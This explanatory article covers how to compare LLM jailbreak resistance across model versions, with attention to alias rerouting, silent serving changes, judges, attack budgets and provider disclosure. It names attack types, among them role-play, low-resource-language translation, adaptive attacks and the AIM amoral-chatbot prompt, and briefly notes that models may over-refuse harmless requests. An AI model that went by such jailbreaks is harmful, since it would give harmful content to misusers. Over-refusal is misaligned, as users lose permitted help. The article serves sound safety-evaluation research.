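# Silent model updates, model retirement and the comparison of jailbreak resistance over time

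## What a fair comparison of old and new models requires

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have safeguards against harmful requests, such as requests for help building a weapon. A jailbreak is an input crafted to make a model produce content that its safeguards should block. Developers regularly release models with new safeguards, and regulators, customers and researchers want to know whether the newer models resist jailbreaks better than the older ones. Researchers could test this by running the same attacks on an old model and a new one and comparing the results. But they can no longer run or interpret many of these tests, because companies change the systems behind models while keeping the same names, alter safeguards without notice and shut old models down.

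### Terms

A model that refuses a plain request will sometimes answer the same request inside a role-play, one of the attack types that Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) found most effective in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*. Researchers summarise such results as an attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests for which an attack obtains a harmful answer. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that the name is a little misleading, because an attacker may try the same request dozens of times and studies usually count that request as one success if any try works. Some studies divide by the number of tries instead, which gives a different quantity under the same name.

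The judge is the person, classifier or language model that decides whether an answer counts as a successful jailbreak. The crudest judge is a list of refusal phrases, such as "I'm sorry" and "I apologize", and any answer that contains none of them counts as a success.

Tests of commercial models usually go through an API (application programming interface), which lets a program send requests to a model on the provider's servers. Each request has to name a model. The name may identify a snapshot, which is one fixed version of the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), or it may be an alias, which the provider can point to a different snapshot at any time. The documentation page for OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes snapshots as a way to "lock in a specific version". *LLM Code Smells* (2026) gives `gpt-4o` as an example of an alias and `gpt-4o-2024-11-20` as one of a snapshot.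 Some names without dates also identify snapshots. Anthropic has used dateless names this way since the 4.6 generation of its Claude models.

The served system is everything that produces the answer a user receives: the model's weights, the system prompt (standing instructions that the provider places before the user's message), safety classifiers that screen requests or answers, the routing of requests to models, and the serving software. For example, *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) reports that Microsoft's Azure cloud puts a content filter in front of OpenAI's GPT-5 models by default, while OpenAI's own API has no such filter. The same model is therefore part of two served systems, and an attack that works on one may fail on the other.

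Deprecation is the announcement that a provider will withdraw a model, and retirement is the date after which requests to it fail. OpenAI, which calls retirement "shutdown", deprecated the snapshot `gpt-5-2025-08-07` in June 2026 with a shutdown date in December, and the model still worked during those six months. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* page lists researchers' loss of access to models for comparative studies as one of the drawbacks of retiring models.

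### The grid of attacks and models

Success rates can be arranged in a grid with a row for each attack and a column for each model. To compare two models fairly, a researcher has to use cells from the same row, so that the attack stays the same while the model changes.

Several teams have run the same set of attacks on both older and newer models. *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) turned 30 published attacks into runnable code and tested them on 10 models with the same requests and the same judge. On average, the attacks succeeded 78.8% of the time against GPT-3.5-Turbo, an early ChatGPT model, and 29.5% against the much later GPT-5.1. *JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) ran 11 attacks on 12 models from the Llama and GPT families, ordering the attacks by publication date and the models by release date. Attacks succeeded less often against newer models, most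 clearly within a family.

Besides the attack and the model, a jailbreak test result depends on the served system, the date, the attack budget and the judge. A comparison of old and new models is fair only if these four stay the same or the researcher can account for the differences.

A fair comparison requires both the test date and the identity of the served system, because providers change what they serve. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, OpenAI updated the snapshot behind `chat-latest`, a name that follows the newest model in its paid ChatGPT plans, on November 24, 2026. Someone who tested `chat-latest` on November 23 and November 25 tested two different snapshots under the same name.

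The attack budget is the number of tries, and the computing effort behind them, that the attacker may use on each request. If every try succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K tries is 1 − (1 − p)^K. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) calculates that an attack that works 1% of the time with one try works about 60% of the time with ninety, although the attack itself is no better. Chouldechova and colleagues found that a well-known paper had compared one method at 89% with a rival at 31%, when the first had 392 sampled answers per request to choose from and the rival had one. They liken this to comparing two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one. In their own test, they put unmodified requests, with no jailbreak, to Llama 2 7B Chat, an open model from Meta, fifty times each at a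 setting that makes its output very random. Their judge counted at least one success for 83% of the requests.

An attack's success rate can also vary widely with its internal settings, such as the number of examples or conversation turns it uses. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) therefore argues for reporting results over a range of settings. Otherwise, a new model can look weaker than an old one because the more recent study allowed many more attempts.

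The choice of judge can change the measured success rate further. Nguyen and colleagues tested an attack that translates requests into languages such as Zulu and Hmong. Its success rate was 96.0% when judged by a list of refusal phrases and 2.7% when judged by a language model that checked whether the answers were specific and convincing. For one of the three models, 31 of 50 answers only translated the request back into English. Huang and colleagues tried existing judges on 330 answers that people had already labelled. One judge caught 98.63% of the real jailbreaks, but more than three quarters of the answers it flagged were false alarms. Another judge caught 25.71% of the real jailbreaks.

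Using one judge throughout helps, but it does not guarantee a fair result. Chouldechova and colleagues give the reason in a formula. If α is the true success rate, the measured rate will on average be

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α),

where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognises and FPR is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. Suppose that α is 50% for both an old and a new model. On the old model's answers the judge has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 30%, so the measured rate is 60%. On the new model's answers it has a TPR of 70% and an FPR of 10%, so the measured rate is 40%. The judge is right 80% of the time on both models, and yet it has produced a 20-point improvement out of nothing. Old and new models write differently, so errors of this sort are a real possibility. The judge may also go away: Fang and colleagues used GPT-4o, and OpenAI plans to shut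 down two of its snapshots in January 2027.

Chance in training adds some uncertainty to each model's results. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that a jailbreak that works on one model may fail on another trained separately on the same data recipe. The models tested were small, with at most a billion parameters, but the result is a reason for caution about any trend based on one old model and one new one.

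### The missing score

In an invented example, researchers publish an attack in 2024 that succeeds on 60% of requests against a leading model of that year. Two years later, the same attack succeeds on 5% of requests against the developer's new model. By then, other researchers have published a new attack that succeeds on 40% of requests against it. All three tests use the same requests, budget and judge.

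| | 2024 model | 2026 model |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 attack | 60% | 5% |
| 2026 attack | x | 40% |

The top row alone would suggest that jailbreaking has almost stopped working. Testing each model against the attack of its own year shows a modest fall in the success rate, from 60% to 40%, but this comparison changes both the attack and the model. Separating their effects requires x, the success rate of the new attack on the old model. The change from 60% to x comes from the attack, and the change from x to 40% comes from the model.

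If x is 95%, the 2026 attack is far stronger than the old one, and its success rate drops from 95% on the old model to 40% on the new one. Resistance to this attack has improved by 55 points, much more than the modest fall suggested.

If x is 40%, the 2026 attack works equally well on both models, and all of the measured progress is in resisting the 2024 attack. An attacker who can use either attack would still succeed less often against the new model, 40% of the time instead of 60%, but only until someone finds a better attack on it.

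A low attack success rate can be misleading. Huang and colleagues observed that smaller models sometimes have lower rates because they cannot follow long, multi-step jailbreak instructions and produce incoherent answers. An attack designed for a capable 2026 model might fail on a 2024 model for the same reason, while a simpler version might easily succeed. A researcher would need to read the failed answers to know whether the old model refused or could not follow the instructions.

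Of the four scores, x is also the most likely to be unavailable. The attack did not exist when the 2024 model was new, and the provider may have retired the model before the attack appeared.

### Why old attacks alone mislead

The top row can mislead a researcher who cannot obtain x. Old attacks are easy to find and run, but developers also read the papers that describe them. They can add examples of a published attack to the training data or build a filter that catches its typical wording, and its success rate will drop whether or not the model has become harder to break in other ways. Maple and colleagues note that a system may even learn to refuse anything that looks like a known jailbreak, including harmless requests.

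Attacks adapted to a defence can succeed far more often than known attacks, so a near-zero success rate for known attacks can be weak evidence of resistance. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) examined 12 defences against jailbreaks and against prompt injections, which are malicious instructions hidden in material that a model reads. Most of the papers that introduced these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. Attacks adapted to each defence got past most of them more than 90% of the time. One defence, RPO, adds a protective prompt that its designers had optimised against earlier attacks, and an adapted attack succeeded against it in 98% of cases. These were research defences, and the full safeguards of a commercial product may do better.

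Commercial models are also harder to compare because their developers may respond to a particular paper. In *For Research Purpose Only* (2026), a team tested a new attack on leading models in May 2026, disclosed it, and later tried it on the newer GPT-5.6 Sol. The attack was much less effective on that model, though it still partly worked. The other attacks they compared it with either failed or were blocked before reaching the model. Such a drop could reflect a generally more robust model, a response to the disclosure, or both, and the scores alone can't show which.

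An old attack can also fail because it was reimplemented badly. When Fang and colleagues rebuilt five attacks from the text of the papers alone, the average success rate was 66.5%. When they could also consult the original code, it was 86.3%. An attack's age is not a reliable guide to whether it still works, either. In their tests, GPT-5.1 completely resisted TAP, an attack from 2023, but AIR, an attack from October 2024, succeeded 78% of the time.

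### Three questions behind a trend claim

The statement that models are "getting harder to jailbreak" can answer three separate questions, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for another.

The top row is the right evidence for whether old attacks still work, and the grids of Huang and Fang and their colleagues suggest that published attacks generally work less well on newer models. This has some value because anyone can copy a published prompt, and blocking it forces a would-be misuser to put in more effort.

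When comparing how well old and new models resist jailbreaks, the score of the best current attack on each model matters more than the average across attacks, because an attacker needs only one method that works. Between GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-5.1, the average in Fang and colleagues' grid fell by 49 points, but the highest score fell only from 100% to 94%. Even 94% may be too low for GPT-5.1, since nearly all the attacks came from papers that had reported results on GPT-4, GPT-4o or GPT-4.1, and nobody had tuned them to the newer model.

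Another approach is to measure what an attack costs. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates how much a systematic attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, meaning one that succeeds more than 75% of the time in at least one area of misuse. The search found none for the most recent Claude and GPT models, so the result for them is only a lower bound on the cost. This measure suits a comparison of old and new models better than an average over old attacks, but it depends on how good the search was.

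A newer model can be easier to jailbreak than an older one. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) compares three Claude models against the same two families of attack. The success rate was 5.76% for Opus 4.8, 2.72% for Fable 5 and 8.19% for Fable 5.1, the newest of the three.

No cell in the grid measures whether people are safer. Nguyen and colleagues caution that a high score from an automated judge does not establish that anyone came to harm. A low score does not rule out harm either. Harm also depends on how many people try, how often they try again, how useful the answers are and what they could have found elsewhere. If the success rate halves while the number of attempts triples, the number of successful jailbreaks rises by half. A more capable model may also give a more dangerous answer on the rare occasions when its safeguards fail. A model can become harder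 to jailbreak by refusing many harmless requests. Chouldechova and colleagues' comparison with medicine applies here too, since a drug that improves survival can still have side effects that matter to the patient.

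## What a model name refers to

To fill a cell of the grid, a researcher sends an attack to a model name and records the score under that name, but the score measures whichever system answered. If the name is an alias, it points to a snapshot, which the provider runs inside a served system. The developer has usually published a safety report, often called a system card or model card, with its own test results for a model of that name. Any of these links between the name, the snapshot, the served system and the report can change or fail while the name stays the same.

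How a comparison goes wrong depends on which link fails. When an alias moves to another snapshot, the new score is for a different snapshot and belongs in a different column of the grid. When the provider changes the system around a snapshot, the score stays in the same column, but a refusal may come from a filter added since the earlier test. If the safety report describes some other version, a researcher cannot safely compare its figures with a test of the current one.

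### A survey of what companies disclose

In August 2026, Abraham and Bucknall published a survey of how much companies disclose about these links. Their central idea is the chain of custody, which in a criminal case is the record of who has handled a piece of evidence. For an AI model, it is public evidence linking the system the developer evaluated to the system now answering requests. They define a silent update as a change in a system or its behaviour that the provider does not publicly tie to a named version and a date.

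The survey covers nine companies that serve their own models through an API: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21. It also covers seven hosts, which run models from several developers: AWS Bedrock, Azure OpenAI, Google Vertex AI, Together AI, Groq, Fireworks AI and Replicate.

The scorecard for the nine providers has 29 questions on versioning, changelogs, differences between the chatbot and the API, deprecation, safety evaluations, reproducibility and outside monitoring. A yes-or-no question is worth one point, and a numerical question, such as the number of days' notice before a retirement, is worth up to three. The maximum is 37 points, or 35 for the two companies without a comparable chatbot. Hosts answer four separate questions worth one point each.

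One person did all the scoring, using public documents, terms of service and ordinary API access. Each score has a source passage, and the evidence includes more than 270 entries, some of them archived copies of pages that had since changed. A co-author checked whether the evidence supported the scores but did not score the companies independently, so nobody knows how often two raters would agree. The zeros are probably more reliable than the totals, because the researchers searched for counterexamples wherever all nine companies scored zero.

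The average was 16.4 points. OpenAI had the most, with 23, although Cohere's 22 out of 35 is a slightly higher percentage. Meta had the fewest, with 8, which may partly reflect a waiting list for its API during the study. The counts that matter most for jailbreak comparisons are these:

| What the provider does | Providers |
|---|---|
| Uses identifiers with a version or date | 9 of 9 |
| Documents how to request a fixed snapshot | 5 of 9 |
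| Publishes a map from aliases to snapshots | 2 of 9 |
| Publishes safety results as numbers | 7 of 9 |
| Compares safety results between versions | 6 of 9 |
| Names the exact snapshot it evaluated | 1 of 9, in part |
| Lets an outsider match an API response to an evaluation | 0 of 9 |

Changelogs do not fill the gaps. Eight of the nine providers keep one, but mostly to announce new models and prices. Either three or four document changes in the behaviour of existing versions. The paper gives four in its text but three in the score beside it, and none of its tables lists the changelog scores. Only two providers flag changes relevant to safety, such as changes in what a model refuses.

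These scores measure disclosure, so a low score does not show that a company changed anything. The survey did not measure how often served systems change without notice.

### Aliases that move

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, shows how far an alias can travel. Abraham and Bucknall counted ten documented releases behind the name `deepseek-chat` in nineteen months. DeepSeek's *Change Log* gives the dates, and adds an eleventh model in April 2026:

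| Date of change | Model behind `deepseek-chat` |
|---|---|
| May 17, 2024 | V2-0517 |
| June 28, 2024 | V2-0628 |
| September 5, 2024 | V2.5 |
| December 10, 2024 | V2.5-1210 |
| December 26, 2024 | V3 |
| March 24, 2025 | V3-0324 |
| August 21, 2025 | V3.1 |
| September 22, 2025 | V3.1-Terminus |
| September 29, 2025 | V3.2-Exp |
| December 1, 2025 | V3.2 |
| by April 24, 2026 | V4-Flash |

A study that ran from September 20 to 30, 2025 would have tested three models under one name. If the researchers had run their attacks in order, they would have tested the first ones on V3.1 and the last ones on V3.2-Exp, and differences between the models would have looked like differences between the attacks.

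Some of the changes were large. DeepSeek reported that the June 2024 release raised the model's win rate against an early GPT-4 snapshot from 41.6% to 68.3% on one test and made the model much better at role-play. Because role-play is a jailbreak technique, an update like this could plausibly affect attack success even if DeepSeek had not changed the model's safety training. The entries for these releases give scores for mathematics, coding and following instructions, but none for refusals or jailbreaks.

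DeepSeek published a version and a date for each release, so these updates were not silent. A reader who knows the date of a test can work out which model it used. A paper that gives only the alias leaves the reader with up to eleven candidates.

For about two weeks in autumn 2025, until October 15, the name `deepseek-chat` referred to two models. DeepSeek had moved the name to V3.2-Exp but kept V3.1-Terminus running at a second web address so that users could compare them. DeepSeek's *V3.1-Terminus Comparison Testing* explains that the address determined which model a request for `deepseek-chat` reached, and that the response included that model's name. This arrangement was close to ideal for comparing jailbreak resistance because the same script could test both models on the same day.

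A version number in a model's name doesn't guarantee that the model stays the same. Requests for `deepseek-v4-flash`, for example, went to three different models in less than five months. DeepSeek introduced the name in April 2026 and replaced the model behind it on July 31 with one that had the same architecture and size but new post-training. Developers usually teach a model what to refuse during post-training, so this kind of update matters a good deal for jailbreak tests. In September the company retired V4 Flash and temporarily sent requests for the name to V4.1 Flash.

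Researchers also cannot reliably tell from a name's form whether it is an alias. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, `claude-sonnet-4-5` is an alias but `claude-sonnet-4-6` is a snapshot. The word "latest" in Google's `gemini-flash-latest` does indicate that the model may change, and Google switched the alias to a new model in January 2026 and to another in May.

### Retired names that still answer

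Google now sends some requests for retired models to a different model, although a researcher would expect those requests to fail. On March 9, 2026, Google shut down Gemini 3 Pro Preview and pointed the name `gemini-3-pro-preview` to version 3.1. In October it began routing requests for `gemini-3.7-flash` to `gemini-3.8-flash`, and requests for `gemini-3.5-flash` to `gemini-3.6-flash`.

On September 18, Google restricted the older Gemini 2.5 models to people who had already used them, but said that they were not deprecated and would stay available "until further notice". It deprecated two of them on November 2. Since December 1, requests for `gemini-2.5-pro` have gone to `gemini-3.8-flash`, and requests for `gemini-2.5-flash` to `gemini-3.5-flash-lite`, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which reproduces Google's announcements. On December 15, Google will start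 sending requests for `gemini-4-argon`, which it released only in October, to `gemini-4-carbon`.

Google announced these changes with dates and the names of the replacements, so they are not silent updates either. Rerouting helps most customers because their products keep working. For a jailbreak researcher, it is worse than an error message because an old test script can keep producing scores for the wrong model.

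Suppose that an attack succeeds on 60% of requests to `gemini-2.5-pro` in November and on 15% in December. A researcher who missed the announcement might conclude that Google had patched the model against the attack, but the two figures come from different models. Now suppose that the researcher runs a new attack in December on both `gemini-2.5-pro` and `gemini-3.8-flash` to learn whether the newer model is more resistant. The scores will be nearly identical because both names lead to the same model, and the researcher may report that nothing has improved. The researcher would also appear to have measured the missing score x from the earlier example, the success rate of a new attack on an old model, but the value would be wrong.

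The replacement for `gemini-2.5-pro` also comes from a different line of models, Flash instead of Pro, so even a researcher who knew about the routing could not attribute the change in score to the newer generation alone.

Some old scripts will need changes before they run. Releasebot lists several features of the 2.5 models that their replacements lack, including the settings that control how random the output is and the option to write the beginning of the model's answer in advance. An attack that depends on either would have to change, and the researcher would then be comparing different attacks as well as different models. The move from Gemini 4 Argon to Carbon is harder to notice because the two accept the same requests at the same prices, although Carbon may spend longer thinking about hard tasks.

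Google does not treat all retired names this way. It simply shut down `gemini-2.0-flash` in June 2026. Google's cloud platform offers separate access to the same models, and a request there for a retired model typically returns an error, according to the platform's documentation. Abraham and Bucknall found that Groq, one of the hosts, automatically redirects requests for older Llama models to newer ones.

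A researcher can guard against most of this by checking the provider's deprecation notices on the day of the test and saving any model name returned with the answers.

### One snapshot in several served systems

A request for a fixed snapshot determines which weights are used. In 2025 Anthropic told developers that models with the same snapshot date "are identical across all platforms and do not change". In its current documentation, Anthropic promises only to keep the weights behind an identifier fixed, and says it may change the request router, the safety classifiers and the sampling logic (the code that picks each word from the model's predictions). It tells customers who notice unexpected differences in a previously stable model that an infrastructure update is the most likely cause.

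Anthropic describes the resulting differences in behaviour as occasional and minor. They may be minor for most customers, but jailbreak tests consist of the requests that safety classifiers are meant to catch.

The system that answers a request also depends on which host the researcher uses. Hosts can differ in filtering, as with Microsoft's default content filter for GPT-5 models, and in numerical precision. Storing a model's weights with fewer bits per number makes the model cheaper to run, but it rounds the weights and may change some answers. Abraham and Bucknall give the example of `gpt-oss-120b`, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Together AI discloses that it serves the model in a format called MXFP4, while Groq does not disclose the precision it uses. Strictly speaking, a host that rounds the weights further is no longer serving the same snapshot. The survey did not test whether precision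 affects jailbreaks, so a difference between two hosts' scores could come from rounding, filtering or chance.

Together AI was the only one of the seven hosts to disclose precision. Every host scored three out of four on the scorecard except Fireworks AI, which scored two, but most did not earn the point for details such as precision. Replicate labels each deployment with a code computed from its contents, so a researcher can check later that the deployment is still the same. Hosts may also retire the same model on different dates.

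Even on one provider's API, the caller may be able to choose the safeguards. In November 2026, DeepSeek added an optional safety check to `deepseek-flash` that reviews requests and answers and returns a refusal marker when it finds a risk. Two teams could test the model on the same day, one with the check and one without, and correctly report different success rates under the same name.

The model behind a chatbot is even harder to identify. Abraham and Bucknall found that none of the seven providers with both a chatbot and an API disclosed which dated snapshot the chatbot was using. Only Mistral included chatbot updates in its developer changelog. The chatbot and the API may also have different system prompts and classifiers. A jailbreak found in a chatbot may therefore fail through the API because of these differences, so its failure in a later API test is poor evidence that the company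 has fixed the vulnerability.

### A watermark on models already in use

Anthropic has changed how some existing Claude models produce text. Its *Claude Platform release notes* for November 3, 2026 announced that text from Claude Mythos 5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 now carries a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that helps identify text as Claude's. The models' identifiers did not change. By early December, the list of watermarked models in Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* also included older models such as Claude Opus 3 and Claude Opus 4.5. The list has no start dates, so a researcher cannot use it to determine whether answers collected from Opus 4.5 in the autumn came before or after the change.

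A language model often has several suitable candidates for the next word and normally uses a random number to pick one. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) explains that, with the watermark, a secret key and the few preceding words determine the choice instead. Someone with the key can later check whether a passage fits the resulting pattern. The method is a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024. Anthropic adopted it to comply with the European Union's AI Act.

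If the watermark changes only the source of the randomness, a model should be as likely as before to give a harmful answer on any single try. Anthropic saw no effect on content, creativity or readability in internal tests, and Google DeepMind found no significant difference in user ratings of its own models. These results are reassuring about the quality of ordinary answers, but Anthropic's article gives no attack success rates with and without the watermark.

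The effect on repeated tries is less certain. The formula 1 − (1 − p)^K assumes independent tries. If the key and the preceding words tend to push the model towards the same choices each time, repeated answers to the same request will be more alike than before. An attack that works 10% of the time on one try would succeed at least once in twenty independent tries about 88% of the time, but only 10% of the time if all twenty answers were identical. The real effect may be far smaller, or absent, since the method may keep enough randomness between answers. A team that allows many tries per request could check by repeating part of its old test and counting how often the answers match.

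On Sonnet 4.6 and several older models, text may lack the watermark if the caller changes the temperature, which controls how random the output is, or either of two related settings. At a temperature of zero, the model always takes the most likely word, so there is no random choice for a watermark to determine. Jailbreak studies often change the temperature, so two studies of Sonnet 4.6 on the same day may differ in whether the watermark was active.

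Researchers comparing results from before and after November should note the watermark, but it is a much smaller problem than Google's rerouting, because the weights are the same and there is no particular reason to expect a large change in single-try scores.

### Matching a safety report to a served system

Even a researcher who knows exactly which system answered may be unable to match it to the developer's own results. OpenAI documented GPT-5 in detail, for example, in a forty-page system card that gives safety scores by category for several variants. As Abraham and Bucknall point out, OpenAI calls the systems it tested `gpt-5-thinking` and `gpt-5-main` in the card. The API, however, offers dated snapshots such as `gpt-5-2025-08-07`, and the card does not show which of them produced the scores.

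Suppose an outside team measures a higher rate of harmful answers from `gpt-5-2025-08-07` than the system card suggests. The team may have used better attacks, or OpenAI may have evaluated a different snapshot or used different safeguards. The team cannot rule out the last two explanations from the published documents.

Anthropic comes closest to closing this gap. Its system card for Claude Opus 4.7 states that the evaluations ran on the final released snapshot, and the model's identifier refers to a fixed snapshot. However, some of the dangerous-capability results are the highest scores from several internal snapshots, including versions without safeguards. Looking for the worst case makes sense, but those scores are for systems that customers could not use. The survey therefore gave Anthropic only partial credit for naming what it had evaluated.

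A snapshot name in the safety report would not be enough to show that the API serves the same system. An API response may name the model that answered, but the provider fills in that name, and no provider in the survey gave outsiders a way to verify that the weights, system prompt and classifiers behind it were the ones described in the report.

All nine companies apply their usage policies to the whole service, not to particular model versions. A change in policy can change what counts as a successful jailbreak. If a company starts to allow a type of answer it used to forbid, an old safety report and a new test may score the same answer differently.

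Outside researchers could supply some of the missing evidence by testing the models, but contracts may discourage them. Abraham and Bucknall judged that six of the nine providers restrict benchmarking, though only Cohere's terms mention it explicitly. The other five, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI, prohibit using their services to build competing products, and the pair counted these clauses because a company could plausibly apply them to benchmarking. The survey's example of enforcement is from July 2025, when Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude under a clause of this kind. Press reports mentioned benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns. OpenAI is a direct competitor, though, so the case is weak evidence of how a provider would treat a university team.

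## Safety changes made without notice

When a provider points a model name at a different model, it usually publishes a date that researchers can check their results against. It is less likely to date changes to how it serves an unchanged model. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, reviewed the public documentation and terms of five developers and one host in October 2026. The documents dated the replacement and retirement of models, but with one exception they did not date changes in serving. None of the terms committed the company to keeping a particular model stable or announcing changes to it.

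Some of these undated changes may be safety patches, which providers make after release to stop a known attack or type of misuse. Others are unrelated to safety but can still raise or lower an attack success rate.

### What a provider can change

A provider can retrain the model and serve new weights. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), each major update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT involved new post-training, often combining many small adjustments that OpenAI had tested separately. Training on examples of a jailbreak can lower its success rate, but training for another purpose can accidentally weaken refusals. *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, a paper from the machine learning conference ICML, shows that tests of a model's answers before an update cannot guarantee safe behaviour after it. An outside tester sees only ordinary answers and refusals in the model's own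 words. If unrelated behaviour also changes, such as the length of answers, the weights may be new, but a new system prompt can have the same effect.

A provider can change the system prompt much faster than the model itself. When the GPT-4o update of April 2025 went wrong, OpenAI edited the prompt late on a Sunday night to reduce the damage, while the return to the earlier model took about 24 hours. A prompt instruction to decline a certain kind of request will stop some attacks, but not those that get the model to disregard its instructions. Instructions about style can also affect test results. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company told its coding tool in April 2026 to keep final answers under 100 words unless a task needed more, and one evaluation fell by 3% for two of the models. A similar limit could lower an attack success rate if the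 judge counts only detailed answers as harmful. Providers often change the prompt in their own apps and leave the API alone, so a difference in results between the two is a useful clue that the prompt has changed.

Safety classifiers work outside the model, checking either the request (input classifiers) or the answer (output classifiers). A new classifier can make a known attack that often succeeded fail almost every time, even though the model is still as vulnerable as before. The tester may receive an error, an answer that breaks off, or a fixed message. OpenAI lists "This content can't be shown" among the messages for some GPT-5.6 requests. API filters blocked some inputs in the test of GPT-5.6 Sol in *For Research Purpose Only*.

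Providers can replace classifiers quickly because they don't have to retrain the model. *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection* (2025) describes a platform that sends new versions of its filters straight into production. The platform keeps every old version unchanged, runs several at once and routes each customer's requests to a particular version, so two teams testing the same model on the same day could encounter different filters. Providers can also keep adjusting safeguards after a model's release. When OpenAI introduced GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, it warned security professionals that its safeguards might affect their work while it calibrated its policies and classifiers.

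A classifier can also trigger a switch to another model. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI Cyber Safety*, explains that OpenAI's coding tool Codex sends requests with signs of suspicious cyber activity to GPT-5.2, which is less capable at such tasks. This could lower the jailbreak success rate if the older model can't produce a working answer, or raise it if that model is easier to jailbreak. Vaughan notes that users can see the switch in a notice and in the model name returned with the answer. The notices may have been added after the switching began, since a forum thread, *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, quotes what appears to be an OpenAI statement that the company still planned to add them.

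Finally, providers can act against accounts, and jailbreak testers send the kind of requests that can trigger such action. According to Vaughan, repeated flags can lead OpenAI to reroute all of an account's Codex requests, including harmless ones, until the user passes verification or the restriction ends. OpenAI may also temporarily revoke an account's access to a model, after which API requests return the error code `cyber_policy`. A test script that counts every error as a failed attack would then record a drop in success rate that the test itself caused. OpenAI also applies fewer classifier refusals to security professionals it has vetted, so an attack may work better from their accounts than from a university's.

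### An attack that falls from 40 to 10

In a hypothetical example, a researcher uses one attack to send 100 harmful test requests to a model in March, and 40 succeed. In June the researcher sends the same 100 requests to the same model name, and 10 succeed. A drop this large would very rarely happen by chance with samples of this size, so something has probably changed.

| Possible cause | Observation that would set it apart |
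|---|---|
| The judge changed | The June judge finds only about 10 successes in the saved March answers |
| The test prompts or code changed | The saved files from March and June differ, and the March files still give about 40 |
| The name moved to another snapshot | All requests, harmless ones included, return a new model name, or the changelog records a switch |
| New weights under the same name | The score falls on every platform that offers the snapshot, even those with other prompts and filters |
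| New system prompt | The score falls in one product but not on another route to the same weights, and the refusals are in the model's own words |
| New input classifier | Failed requests return an error or fixed message, and the usage record shows that the model generated nothing |
| New output classifier | The answer breaks off, or the usage record shows text that never arrived |
| Rerouting of flagged requests | The returned model name changes for these requests but not for harmless ones |
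| Action against the account | A colleague's account without any flags still gets about 40 on the same day |
| New default settings | The score returns to about 40 when the researcher sets the March values explicitly |
| Serving fault | Harmless tasks also get worse, and the score recovers when the provider repairs the fault |

The researcher can make the first two checks only if the March prompts and answers are on file. Facchini ran a test in two rounds a year apart, saved the prompts each time and confirmed that the files were identical to the byte, which ruled out the prompts as a cause. *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* (2026) also recommends recording the returned model name for every call.

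Other checks depend on what the provider reveals. The returned model name is only the provider's statement, and a filter could return a message that reads like a refusal by the model. New weights and a hidden system prompt are the hardest causes to tell apart, and an outsider may have no way to do so if the provider uses the same prompt on every route to the model. Several causes can also act at once.

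It helps to look at the individual requests as well as the total. Suppose that in June an input classifier blocks 70 of the 100 requests and the model answers 10 of the other 30. Comparing the 33% success rate on those 30 with March's 40% on all 100 doesn't show whether the model itself has changed, because the classifier did not select the 30 at random. A better comparison uses the March results for the same 30 requests. If 12 of them succeeded in March, the model has changed little on these requests, and the other 28 successes from March are now among the blocked ones. Nobody outside the company can tell what the model would do with the 70 blocked requests.

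A safety change applied to all of a company's models can be mistaken for an improvement in the newest one. For example, a company might add the same classifier to all its models in May. A researcher who gave the old model a score of 40 in March, then first tested its successor in June and got 10, would see a 30-point improvement. But re-testing the old model in June would also give 10. Customers are better protected against this attack than they were in March, but they would be just as well protected if they had stayed with the old model.

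### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), the best-known study of changing models, compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on several kinds of task. One part used 100 sensitive questions that the models were not supposed to answer directly. The researchers sent the questions through the API with the default system prompt and a low temperature to reduce randomness. They then read all the responses themselves and counted the direct answers.

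They then repeated the questions with AIM, the jailbreak with the most user votes on a website that collected jailbreaks. The AIM prompt sets up a story in which the model has to play an amoral chatbot without filters.

| Share of questions answered | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, plain question | 21% | 5% |
| GPT-4, with AIM | 78% | 31% |
| GPT-3.5, plain question | 2% | 8% |
| GPT-3.5, with AIM | 100% | 96% |

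GPT-4 became much more resistant to this attack in three months, while GPT-3.5 barely changed. GPT-3.5 answered six more of the plain questions than before, a small rise that could be chance. GPT-4's responses to the sensitive questions also shrank from more than 600 characters to about 140, partly because it stopped explaining its refusals. Chen and colleagues thought OpenAI had probably added a stronger safety layer to GPT-4, but they could not confirm this.

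The researchers queried two dated snapshots of each model, both available through OpenAI's API at the time. Their results therefore show a change between snapshots. People often cite the study as evidence that a model can change while its name stays the same, but it does not show that any one snapshot changed.

In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Narayanan and Kapoor objected to popular readings of the paper by Chen and colleagues. A model acquires its capabilities in pre-training, the long and expensive first stage of training. Fine-tuning, which comes later and costs far less, determines how it behaves. A change in behaviour is therefore weak evidence that a capability has been lost. In one of the paper's tests, the share of GPT-4's programs that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%. The June snapshot put formatting marks around its code, and once Chen and colleagues removed them,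 70% of its programs passed.

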